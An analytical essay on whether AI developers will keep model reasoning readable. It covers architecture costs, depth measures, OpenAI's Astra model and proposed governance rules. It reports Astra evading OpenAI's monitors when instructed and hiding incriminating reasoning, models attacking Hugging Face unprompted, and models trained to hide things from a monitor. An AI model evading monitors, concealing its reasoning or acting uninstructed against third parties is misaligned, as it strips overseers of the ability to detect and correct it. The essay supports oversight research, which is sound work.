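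That October, David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was damaging start-ups by encouraging states to regulate. Amodei replied that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

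The exemption is a better answer to Sacks than the appeal to customers, because anyone can check it in the law. The law also binds Anthropic, but Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan, so its support for this law is only weak evidence that it would accept an expensive rule.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, largely "without substantial human intervention". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Meta had released many such models and stood to lose from the rules he feared. Companies are usually reluctant to admit that their products have been misused, as Anthropic did, but it published too little technical detail for outsiders to confirm how much of the work the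 AI had done. The attackers used a closed model, so the incident was not evidence that open models were worse.

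## What it costs to switch AI training methods and architectures

An AI developer that favours readable reasoning today could change its mind when a cheaper design appears, as Virgin Atlantic did about four-engined aircraft. While Virgin had to replace a fleet, the developer would mainly have to train a new model, which it does every year or two anyway.

### What holds a design in place

| | Power reactor | Airliner | AI chip | Leading AI model |
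|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 60 years, in Dow's plans for Texas | 20 to 30 years | Several years | About two years for GPT-4 in ChatGPT |
| Pace of change | Over 40 years between American permits for commercial reactors without light water | Four generations of the Boeing 737 in 50 years | Two to three years to develop a new chip | GPT-3 in 2020, GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-5 in 2025, GPT-6 in 2026 |
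| Changing design | Build a new plant | Buy aircraft and retrain pilots | Rewrite software or buy new chips | Train a new model |
| Copying a rival | Years of licensing and construction | Years of design and certification | Needs an advanced factory | Sometimes a few months |
| What the new design can reuse | The site and grid connection | Airports | Data centres | Chips, data and most software |

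*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. A chip made economic sense only if its intended use would last more than three years. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017.

But a developer can usually keep its chips when it changes its model. Raschka, who writes about AI architectures, reports that Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips. OpenAI could reuse them for a model with a different architecture if that model relied on similar arithmetic.

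Converting a finished model to a new architecture is less attractive than training a new model. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers found that training their small looped transformer from scratch worked better than converting an ordinary transformer. It therefore makes sense for a developer that wants a new architecture to wait for its next training run, when the change adds little to what it already planned to spend. Developers get this chance about every two years, more often than utilities can change designs.

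### Two changes of course since 2017

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time and carry information from each word to the next. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which can process all the words of a training text at once. This suited graphics chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel.

Transformers also made better use of long texts. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that a transformer's predictions kept improving as the preceding text grew well past 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those of LSTMs, the main recurrent design, stopped improving after about 100. Google and OpenAI both released transformer language models in 2018, and within a few years nearly all leading language models were transformers.

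The move to reasoning models was faster still. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's chain of thought from users, but this secrecy gave it a lead of only a few months. DeepSeek published its model and described the training method, which made it easier for others to copy.

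Reasoning models were also easier to adopt, because developers could add a stage of reinforcement learning to models they already had. Readable reasoning spread through the industry in less than six months, mostly because it made models more capable. A less readable method that offered a similar gain in capability might spread just as fast.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks depend on. The rival approach, symbolic AI, suited the programming languages of the time.

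Neural networks began to work well only when researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hardware may be holding back other designs now. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips tuned for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. Hooker concedes that it is hard to show how a neglected idea would have fared on different hardware.

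Existing hardware gives readable reasoning some protection, but only against certain rivals. A looped transformer suits existing chips because it does the same kind of arithmetic as an ordinary one. The chips are less suited to training a model that passes its internal state from each word to the next. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) explain that exact training would make each position wait for the one before it, the same problem recurrent networks had. They approximate it with several passes over the whole text, so for the same training compute, their model sees only about half as many distinct tokens as an ordinary transformer of twice the depth.

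Know-how built up around an existing design can also make it harder to replace. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a small change to the transformer that rescales the signal between groups of layers and feeds an earlier signal back in. The new design's advantage over a standard transformer grew with model size when they used settings tuned for the new design, but not when they used the standard transformer's settings.

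Short trials can mislead in the same way. *LoopTitan* (2026) found no gain from a looped design after 625 million tokens of training, but found one with longer training. A developer that tests an unfamiliar design only briefly, using settings borrowed from another design, may wrongly reject it.

Safety tools are another investment in one architecture. A monitor that reads chains of thought stops working if the model no longer writes them. Redwood Research (2026) warns that some new architectures, including ones that let AI agents communicate in internal numbers, could rapidly make monitoring much harder. But *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* found that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. Even so, overseers would have to build new tools and learn how far to trust them.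 This extra work will deter a developer from switching only if the developer, its customers or its regulators value the old tools.

### Why plentiful computing power weakens lock-in

A developer with enough computing power can try many designs on small models and build only the best one at full size. The main experiments by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues used up to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations per model. They estimate that a modern training run uses $10^{25}$, so each trial took at most one hundred-thousandth as much computation. They then trained a model with eight times more computation than any they had used to fit their performance curves, and it did slightly better than predicted.

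Early reactor builders had to build five reactors to compare five designs at full size. In AI, researchers at ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft all published experiments with looped or recurrent designs in 2026, even though ordinary transformers were working well. Their search for alternatives suggests that the industry is not locked into one design.

Researchers have mostly explored alternatives close to the transformer. Looped transformers are easy to test because they are still transformers, while a design that needs its own chip may never be tested properly. Lock-in therefore hinders distant alternatives more than close ones. This is bad for keeping AI reasoning readable, because some of the closest alternatives do more of their computation between written words, where people can't read it.

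Model depth is a partial exception. According to Vegesna and Dahal, leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier, while most other quantities have grown many times over. The simpler explanation is that the deepest layers in a standard transformer tend to contribute very little, so adding more was a poor use of money, but lock-in could also be the cause.

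### The monitorability tax

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo use "monitorability tax" to mean the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. They argue that the form of coordination needed depends on how this cost compares with the benefit to society. The tax is equivalent to the cost penalty described for earlier technologies, in this case for choosing a design whose reasoning people can read.

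Suppose a readable model costs $C$ to train, and a less readable design reaches the same ability with $m$ times less computation. The developer could then match the readable model for $C/m$, so restraint costs

$$C - \frac{C}{m} = C\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If $C$ is $1 billion and $m$ is 1.6, the less readable run costs $625 million and the tax is $375 million per run.

A developer would probably spend the full $1 billion on the less readable design rather than save the $375 million, and get a model that would cost $1.6 billion to match with a readable design. Competitors that spent $1 billion on a readable design would then have less capable models, which is harder to tolerate than a larger bill.

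A deeper design should be compared with the best readable design, which may be better than today's. In experiments by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, the small change to the signal between layers made training 1.25 times as efficient without adding any layers. A deeper design that included the same change made it 1.55 times as efficient. On a $1 billion run, the deeper design would save $355 million and the small change alone would save $200 million, so staying shallow would cost an extra $155 million.

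Some of the cost comes from using the model rather than training it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could reach ability comparable to that of a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation for each answer. If the extra computation cost one cent per answer, a developer whose model gave a billion answers a month would pay an additional $120 million a year.

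### What looped and deeper models have gained

A looped model can look more efficient than it is. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, but the model stores only half as many layers. Early studies often compared looped models with ordinary ones of the same stored size, so the looped models used more computation. A fair test of training efficiency gives both kinds of model equal computation.

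On that test, plain looping did badly. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 small models that ran the same number of layers per word but reused them to different degrees. Running a block of layers $r$ times was worth about $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks, so four runs were worth 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

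Looping did better in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only a few of many sub-networks. In *SMELT* (2026), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran the middle half of the layers twice. They narrowed the layers to offset the extra computation, then added sub-networks to restore the model's total size. Within the range of their experiments, the looped design needed 6.8 to 18.0 percent less training computation to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Three or four passes did worse than two.

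In the Meta study *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) also found that each extra pass adds less than the last. With equal training computation, their looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests, but it needed more computation per answer than its size would suggest. This trade-off suits a phone with little memory better than a data centre serving millions of people.

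The largest gains came from adding depth partway through training. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues started with a shallower model and later copied some of its layers, which avoided wasting computation on depth the model could not yet use. At $10^{20}$ operations, this method matched a standard transformer's accuracy with 1.55 times less computation. Looping, which reuses the same layers instead of copying them, reduced that figure to 1.36. Looping helped more when the models were trained on the same small body of text ten times, which could become important as developers run short of new text.

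The table converts these results into savings on a $1 billion run. Even the measured gains may not hold at that scale.

| Design | Training size (operations) | Less computation for the same result | Basis | Saving on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers run twice | $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ | 6.8–18.0% | Curves fitted to runs in this range | $68–180 million |
| Middle layers run twice | $10^{22}$ | 19.6–23.5% | Projection | $196–235 million |
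| Loops added during training | $10^{20}$ | 26% (1.36 times) | Measurement | $265 million |
| Layers added during training | $10^{20}$ | 35% (1.55 times) | Measurement | $355 million |
| Layers added during training | $10^{25}$ | 63% (2.7 times) | Projection | $630 million |
| Layers added during training | $10^{26}$ | 68% (3.1 times) | Projection | $677 million |

The last projection comes from Vegesna and Dahal, who work at Q Labs, favour much deeper networks and helped write the study it relies on, so it is not an independent check. It also extrapolates a very long way from a small difference between their fitted curves, which fall with exponents of 0.1112 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the deeper one. From these they calculate that the deeper transformer's advantage grows by about 12 percent with each tenfold increase in computation, from 1.6 at $10^{20}$ to 3.1 at $10^{26}$.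 If the true difference between the exponents were half as large, the advantage at $10^{26}$ would be about 2.2.

None of these figures measures what a developer would gain by giving up written reasoning, because looped and deeper models can still write a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They inserted a silent "thought" step, which produces no word, between each pair of ordinary tokens. At the largest training budget they tested, the model with one such step nearly matched an ordinary transformer of twice the depth trained with the same amount of computation, scoring 0.718 against 0.717 on a measure where lower is better. It had about 46 percent fewer parameters, so it would need less memory, but it did not reduce the computation needed for training. The study did not compare these silent steps with a written chain of thought on hard problems.

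Vegesna and Dahal think silent reasoning should eventually outperform written reasoning. They argue that a model's final layer holds roughly 100,000 bits of information but a written token carries only about 17, so writing out each step discards most of it. This is a reason to expect a gain, but its size is uncertain because much of the discarded information may be useless for the next step. Vegesna and Dahal still recommend developing depth and written reasoning together until researchers can translate silent reasoning into words.

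The extra training time that looped models need could also change quickly. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports cutting the training time of a small model with 12 loops from 26.1 hours to 12.6 by training the loops in groups of three. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a related shortcut made each loop less useful, so this method may have the same drawback.

### Easy to adopt, easy to abandon

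In Arthur's model, a government that acts late pays far more to move buyers to the safer design. Developers choose a design again for each new AI model, so a government that waits for better evidence loses less than it would with reactors. If researchers found a more readable architecture that worked equally well, the leading developers could probably adopt it within one or two model generations.

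AI developers could abandon readable reasoning as quickly as they could adopt it. France still had gas-graphite reactors running more than 20 years after it gave up the design, because replacing them took time and money. An AI developer could drop readable reasoning in a single training run, on chips it already owns, and outsiders might not notice. If the projections for deeper models are roughly right, the temptation to do so will also grow as training runs get larger. Developers would have to choose readable AI again with every generation, and would usually have to give up more each time to keep it.

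Weak lock-in therefore helps most at the start, and does more harm than good once readable designs cost more than the alternatives. Researchers can reduce the temptation to abandon readable designs by making them more efficient. Large customers could make switching harder by building audits and monitoring systems that need readable text, much as offices full of trained typists helped keep QWERTY in use.

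Choosing a more readable design would also be dangerous if the choice held for a while and then collapsed, because developers would have kept buying chips in the meantime and could switch them all to the less readable design at once. AI systems would then suddenly become more capable just as overseers lost the ability to read their reasoning.

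## Attempts to keep AI reasoning in readable text

AI companies have little equipment that commits them to readable reasoning, but since 2025 researchers at rival companies have tried to make it a shared preference. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that tested how strong that preference was.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer can do many computations at once but only a limited number in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the model can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs, then one. Other problems have no such shortcut because each step needs the result of the one before.

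Suppose a puzzle takes 300 steps of this second kind and each layer can do one. A model with 100 layers gets a third of the way in one pass through them. To continue, it has to write down its partial result and read it back in at the first layer, which it does twice before it gives the answer. If it ran its layers twice for each word, it would have to write down a partial result only once, and if it ran them three times, it could go straight to the answer.

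Korbak and colleagues note that models need to write out their reasoning only on hard problems. On easier ones, models tend to do so anyway, but further training could remove that tendency. Even on hard problems, people may not understand what a model writes. Some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a crude guide to how much a model can do silently, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more exact measure. The three Google DeepMind researchers break a network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and connect them in a circuit. The circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output. Since engineers can lay out the same calculation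 wastefully, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that does the job:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $f$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The researchers limit the circuit's size so that it can't just be a huge table of ready-made answers. They mark every point where the calculation passes through something people can read, such as a written word. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one marked point and the next.

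In a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple cut-off, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the cut-off (one step). The output multiplies and adds in three steps, so the total depth is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$.

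Nobody can search every possible circuit for a real model, so the researchers calculate an upper bound on depth from one good circuit. For Google's largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a bound of 4,490. The researchers also published a program that estimates the depth of a new design in seconds, though its estimates for these models were about 28 percent higher than the hand calculations.

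Changing the architecture can matter far more than lengthening the text. The table applies the DeepMind formulas, without their constant factors, to a model with $L = 100$ layers, a width of $D = 4{,}096$ numbers and a text of $T = 65{,}536$ tokens. The looped figure is four times the ordinary one.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log_2 T + \log_2 D)$ | 2,800 |
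| Looped transformer, four runs | $4L(\log_2 T + \log_2 D)$ | 11,200 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log_2 D$ | About 790,000 |
| Latent reasoning, 10,000 steps | $10{,}000 \times L(\log_2 T + \log_2 D)$ | 28 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between tasks | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

All of this depends on judging what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They also suggest asking whether developers trained the model mainly to imitate human writing, which would be a reason to expect its text to be readable. That reason gets weaker as developers use more reinforcement learning.

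### From company policy to industry norm

OpenAI had a policy on chains of thought before it had any public policy on architecture. When it released o1 in September 2024, it said it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, because it wanted to see the model's thoughts unaltered. A model penalized for writing down a bad intention may just learn not to write it down.

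OpenAI later broke this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how some of the company's training had graded chains of thought. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm to monitorability, and set up a system to detect repeats. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry. Because a developer can break its own policy without noticing, there is good reason to have automatic checks even where nobody intends to cheat.

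In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues turned one company's practice into a request to AI developers generally. The authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, writing as individuals, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. The authors asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider monitorability when deciding what to train and release. For example, a company might explain in the system card why it released a model with an unreadable architecture, or go back to an earlier version of a model that became harder to monitor during training. The paper did not set a minimum score or rule out any particular design.

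In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, went a little further. Its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises, "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". The preference would last until researchers could learn as much by examining a model's internal numbers. The Forum also said that other considerations might override its recommendations.

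"All else equal" leaves many decisions uncovered, because a developer usually considers a new architecture when it promises to be cheaper or more capable. The Forum did give one example of a tradeoff, in which a company might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Competition is likely to produce the harder case, in which a change offers a large gain for a modest loss of legibility.

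Outsiders got better tools for checking monitorability in April 2026, when Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in OpenAI's monitorability suite and the code for scoring it (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

### Astra and the factor of two

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

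Some critics thought OpenAI had broken a promise. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. But the position paper had asked companies only to weigh monitorability and report on it, and the Forum's preference included an escape clause, so the critics were defending a stricter norm than any the industry had written down. Others worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

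Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the position paper. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but replied that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. On this view, a model's total depth matters more than how it reaches that depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the day after the report, agrees that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

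Doubling a model's depth through looping falls far short of the worst fears, since full latent reasoning could multiply depth by thousands. But ordinary transformers deepen slowly, and Redwood Research estimates that this doubling is equivalent to years of normal growth. The forum post also cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. Extra loops probably help less than extra layers, and the experimenters were not very confident in their estimate.

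Greenblatt then asked whether OpenAI could increase Astra's depth later. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the developer of a looped one may be able to increase its depth after training, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing out its steps, and whether its design would make much greater depth attractive in the next model. None of these questions can be answered from Pachocki's figure.

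Experiments with small models have had mixed results when running more loops than were used in training. According to the forum post, a research model called Huginn trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, while another team's looped models became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Loopie, the largest looped model in the post's survey, uses only two loops. If more loops stop helping so soon, competition will not push developers to use hundreds of them.

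OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison would be harder to interpret if the flags depended partly on chains of thought that had become less revealing.

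### How much of the decline is due to architecture?

Pachocki had said that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November, Pachocki and others published evidence on this in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one.

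Models that predicted text more accurately before reinforcement learning were better at silent reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over its chain of thought. The researchers call silent reasoning ability and control over the chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

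In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the models' lack of control as a safeguard. Six months later, OpenAI reported that its newest model had more control over its chain of thought. A safeguard that depends on models doing something badly may disappear as they improve, even if nobody sets out to remove it.

Redwood Research says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. OpenAI knows much more about the model, but also has an interest in showing that its own architecture is not at fault. An outside team could learn a good deal by running Astra with different numbers of loops and testing how much its written reasoning still reveals, as researchers have done with the much smaller Ouro models.

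As of December 2026, each developer still decides for itself whether to keep its models' reasoning in readable text. Even if every company gave up looped architectures, better base models and more reinforcement learning could still weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, so a rule about architecture would address only part of the problem.

### A rule about design or a rule about results

Shortly before the news about Astra, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a performance rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its full ability. The monitor could use any method of examining the model's internals that the company used in practice.

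The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about architecture could all accept it. Someone who thinks latent reasoning will be easy to interpret can use the test to show that it is. But the result depends on how much pressure the testers put on the model. Hubinger calls this the trickiest question and suggests matching the pressure a model would realistically face in training, since training it directly against the monitor would probably be too severe a test.

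One reply on the forum argues for a design rule under which companies agree in advance not to train neuralese models. By the time a company can run a sabotage test, it has paid for the training run and its staff want to use the model, so they will dispute the test's method or try a cheap repair instead of starting again. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, while a readable chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

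Hubinger answered that companies would find it easier to drop a new architecture from their next model once they had evidence of harm. The reply expressed doubt that clear evidence would arrive in time. Suppose silent reasoning improves by 20 percent per generation in the old design and 40 percent in the new one, from the same starting point. After one generation the new design is only 17 percent ahead, which might look like noise. After four it is 85 percent ahead, but by then the company has built four generations of products on it.

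The reply proposes combining the two rules, which seems the better approach because a design rule can stop an expensive project before it starts, and a test can catch a decline not caused by the architecture.

### Where to set a limit on depth

Limiting how many operations an AI can perform in a row without passing through readable words requires a standard way to count them. Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, has suggested that an AI no longer relies mainly on text once it can perform more than 100,000 such operations. Roger counts about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth would reach the threshold after about 250 loops.

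Redwood Research has published a more detailed method, with a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, so its depth is about $96 \times (56 + 11 + 17) = 8{,}064$. By this count, the same limit of 100,000 allows only 12 loops. Companies that agreed on a limit but not on how to calculate depth could differ by a factor of 20.

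Redwood also defines which text counts as readable. The model must have learned its words from material people can understand, and the developer must not add meaningless new symbols or use words as a code for internal numbers. However, text still counts if ordinary reinforcement learning has made it illegible. This makes depth easy to calculate before training, but it ignores one of the main ways reasoning may become unreadable.

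No openly published model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000 by Redwood's method, so a ceiling somewhat above that would stop extreme designs without affecting current ones. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such loose limits would be of little use. He asked specialists in circuit complexity, who said that you can infer much about what a circuit can do from a limit on its depth only if the limit is very low. A ceiling could therefore slow a race towards latent reasoning, but it would not be proof that any model below it is safe.

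### Who could check, and who could defect

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that, before any limits are set, companies regularly publish the approximate depth of their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, if these are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies could report this as a multiple of an open model's depth, which anyone can calculate. They would also publish how they trade performance against monitorability. The proposal would not require them to study alternative designs, as a duty to assess safer designs would.

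Outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the architecture. Redwood suggests that they interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements. This could work because many people at a large company know roughly how its models work. The public first heard about Astra's recurrent depth from someone who apparently knew of its development. But leaks depend on someone choosing to take the risk, and a small team working on a secret prototype might go unnoticed.

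| Instrument | What a checker would need | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary preference | Public statements | Decide that other considerations outweigh it |
| Disclosure of depth | Interviews, whistleblowers or technical records | Leave out a prototype |
| Ceiling on depth | The architecture and the number of loops in use | Add loops after the inspection |
| Sabotage test | The model and its monitor | Use weak testers or easy tasks |
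| National law | Power to inspect and penalise | Develop the model abroad |

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that companies could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable if doing so costs little, while a government could require it of every advanced developer in its jurisdiction. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, add international agreements to these options. They want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance now, before anyone knows how large this cost, called the monitorability tax, will be.

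The legal argument became more concrete in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Investigators worked out what had happened partly by reading the models' chains of thought. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies should not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize. A law based on this principle could require a developer to be able to reconstruct why its system caused serious harm, and let the developer decide how to do so instead of banning particular architectures.

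The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including a high-level description of the architecture. The code mentions transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, but does not require developers to prefer one architecture over another.

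Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest to check and the hardest to control. Redwood found that two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have much greater depth per layer than standard transformers. It considers Kimi-K3's partly recurrent design somewhat concerning. It attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the measure, which counts a long chain of very small calculations as serious reasoning. A law that copied the formula would have penalised a design that the formula's inventors consider harmless.

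An agreement among American companies would not bind foreign developers. Even if foreign developers joined, other people could download their open models and train them to reason silently. American companies could then cite foreign competition as a reason to leave the agreement. A closed model made abroad would be even harder to check, because its answers don't show how many times it ran its layers. An international rule would need inspectors, cooperative employees or some other source of information from inside the company.

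### The argument that the preference cannot last

Some people who value readable reasoning think it is too fragile to protect. In a forum comment on the 2025 position paper, one person warned that developers tend to cross safety lines when this matters for capability and poses no serious, immediate danger. The commenter's example was reinforcement learning that rewards a correct result however the model reached it. Avoiding this was once a line of some kind, the commenter said, but companies crossed it quickly once it became useful. The commenter expected companies to do the same with a rule against training the chain of thought.

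*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is now, and sees no promising backup plan at OpenAI. If that is right, preferring readable reasoning can still give companies time, but they need to use it to develop other methods. Delaney and colleagues likewise want outside researchers to work on monitoring the next generation of architectures in case the present one does not last.

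Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 3, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because training had shortened its chain of thought and another because training had taught it to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

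Nobody has yet shown that this method works on a frontier model, and a developer that tried it would have to relax the rule against training chains of thought directly. It also works only on written reasoning. It might repair damage done by earlier training, but it could not make a model with a deep architecture write down steps it no longer needs to write.

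## What past cases can and cannot show about AI

Some people who value readable reasoning in AI expect developers to give it up as soon as a less readable design works better. People have faced tempting and dangerous technologies before, and those cases offer some evidence about whether this will happen. How much they can show depends on how researchers choose and count them.

### Counting technologies that nobody built

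Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, though Maas says many need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Maas, sorts some of the examples by cause.

Some technologies came late, for one of six reasons. Weavers had worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other delays came from cultural taste, government policy (such as a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan), political infighting, or earlier technical choices, as when funding went to symbolic AI instead of neural networks.

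Maas also lists ten groups of technologies that people deliberately abandoned or never pursued. The examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, an early Soviet version of the internet, and a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Maas thinks lists of technologies that states chose not to build are too short. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built but mostly forget the ones they decided against, and some of those decisions left no public record. Even when a record exists, later readers may assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could.

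This is a good reason to think restraint has been more common than it looks, but it doesn't show how common. To work that out, someone would also have to count the times when people had the chance to pursue a dangerous technology and took it. For example, 160 cases of restraint would be 80 percent of 200 opportunities but only 4 percent of 4,000. Failed attempts at restraint, such as a scientist's warning that colleagues ignored, can also be missing from the record.

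Some of the cases may also have ordinary explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries seem a simpler reason.

### How the definition changes the count

The number of "safety-motivated" cases depends heavily on the definition. The table applies four definitions to Maas's ten abandoned groups, using only the reasons Maas gives.

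| What counts as safety-motivated | Groups out of ten |
|---|---|
| Risk was the only reason | 0 |
| Risk was one of the reasons | 2 |
| Risk or a treaty was one of the reasons | 3 |
| The group includes a weapon or a nuclear-powered aircraft, whatever the reason | 7 |

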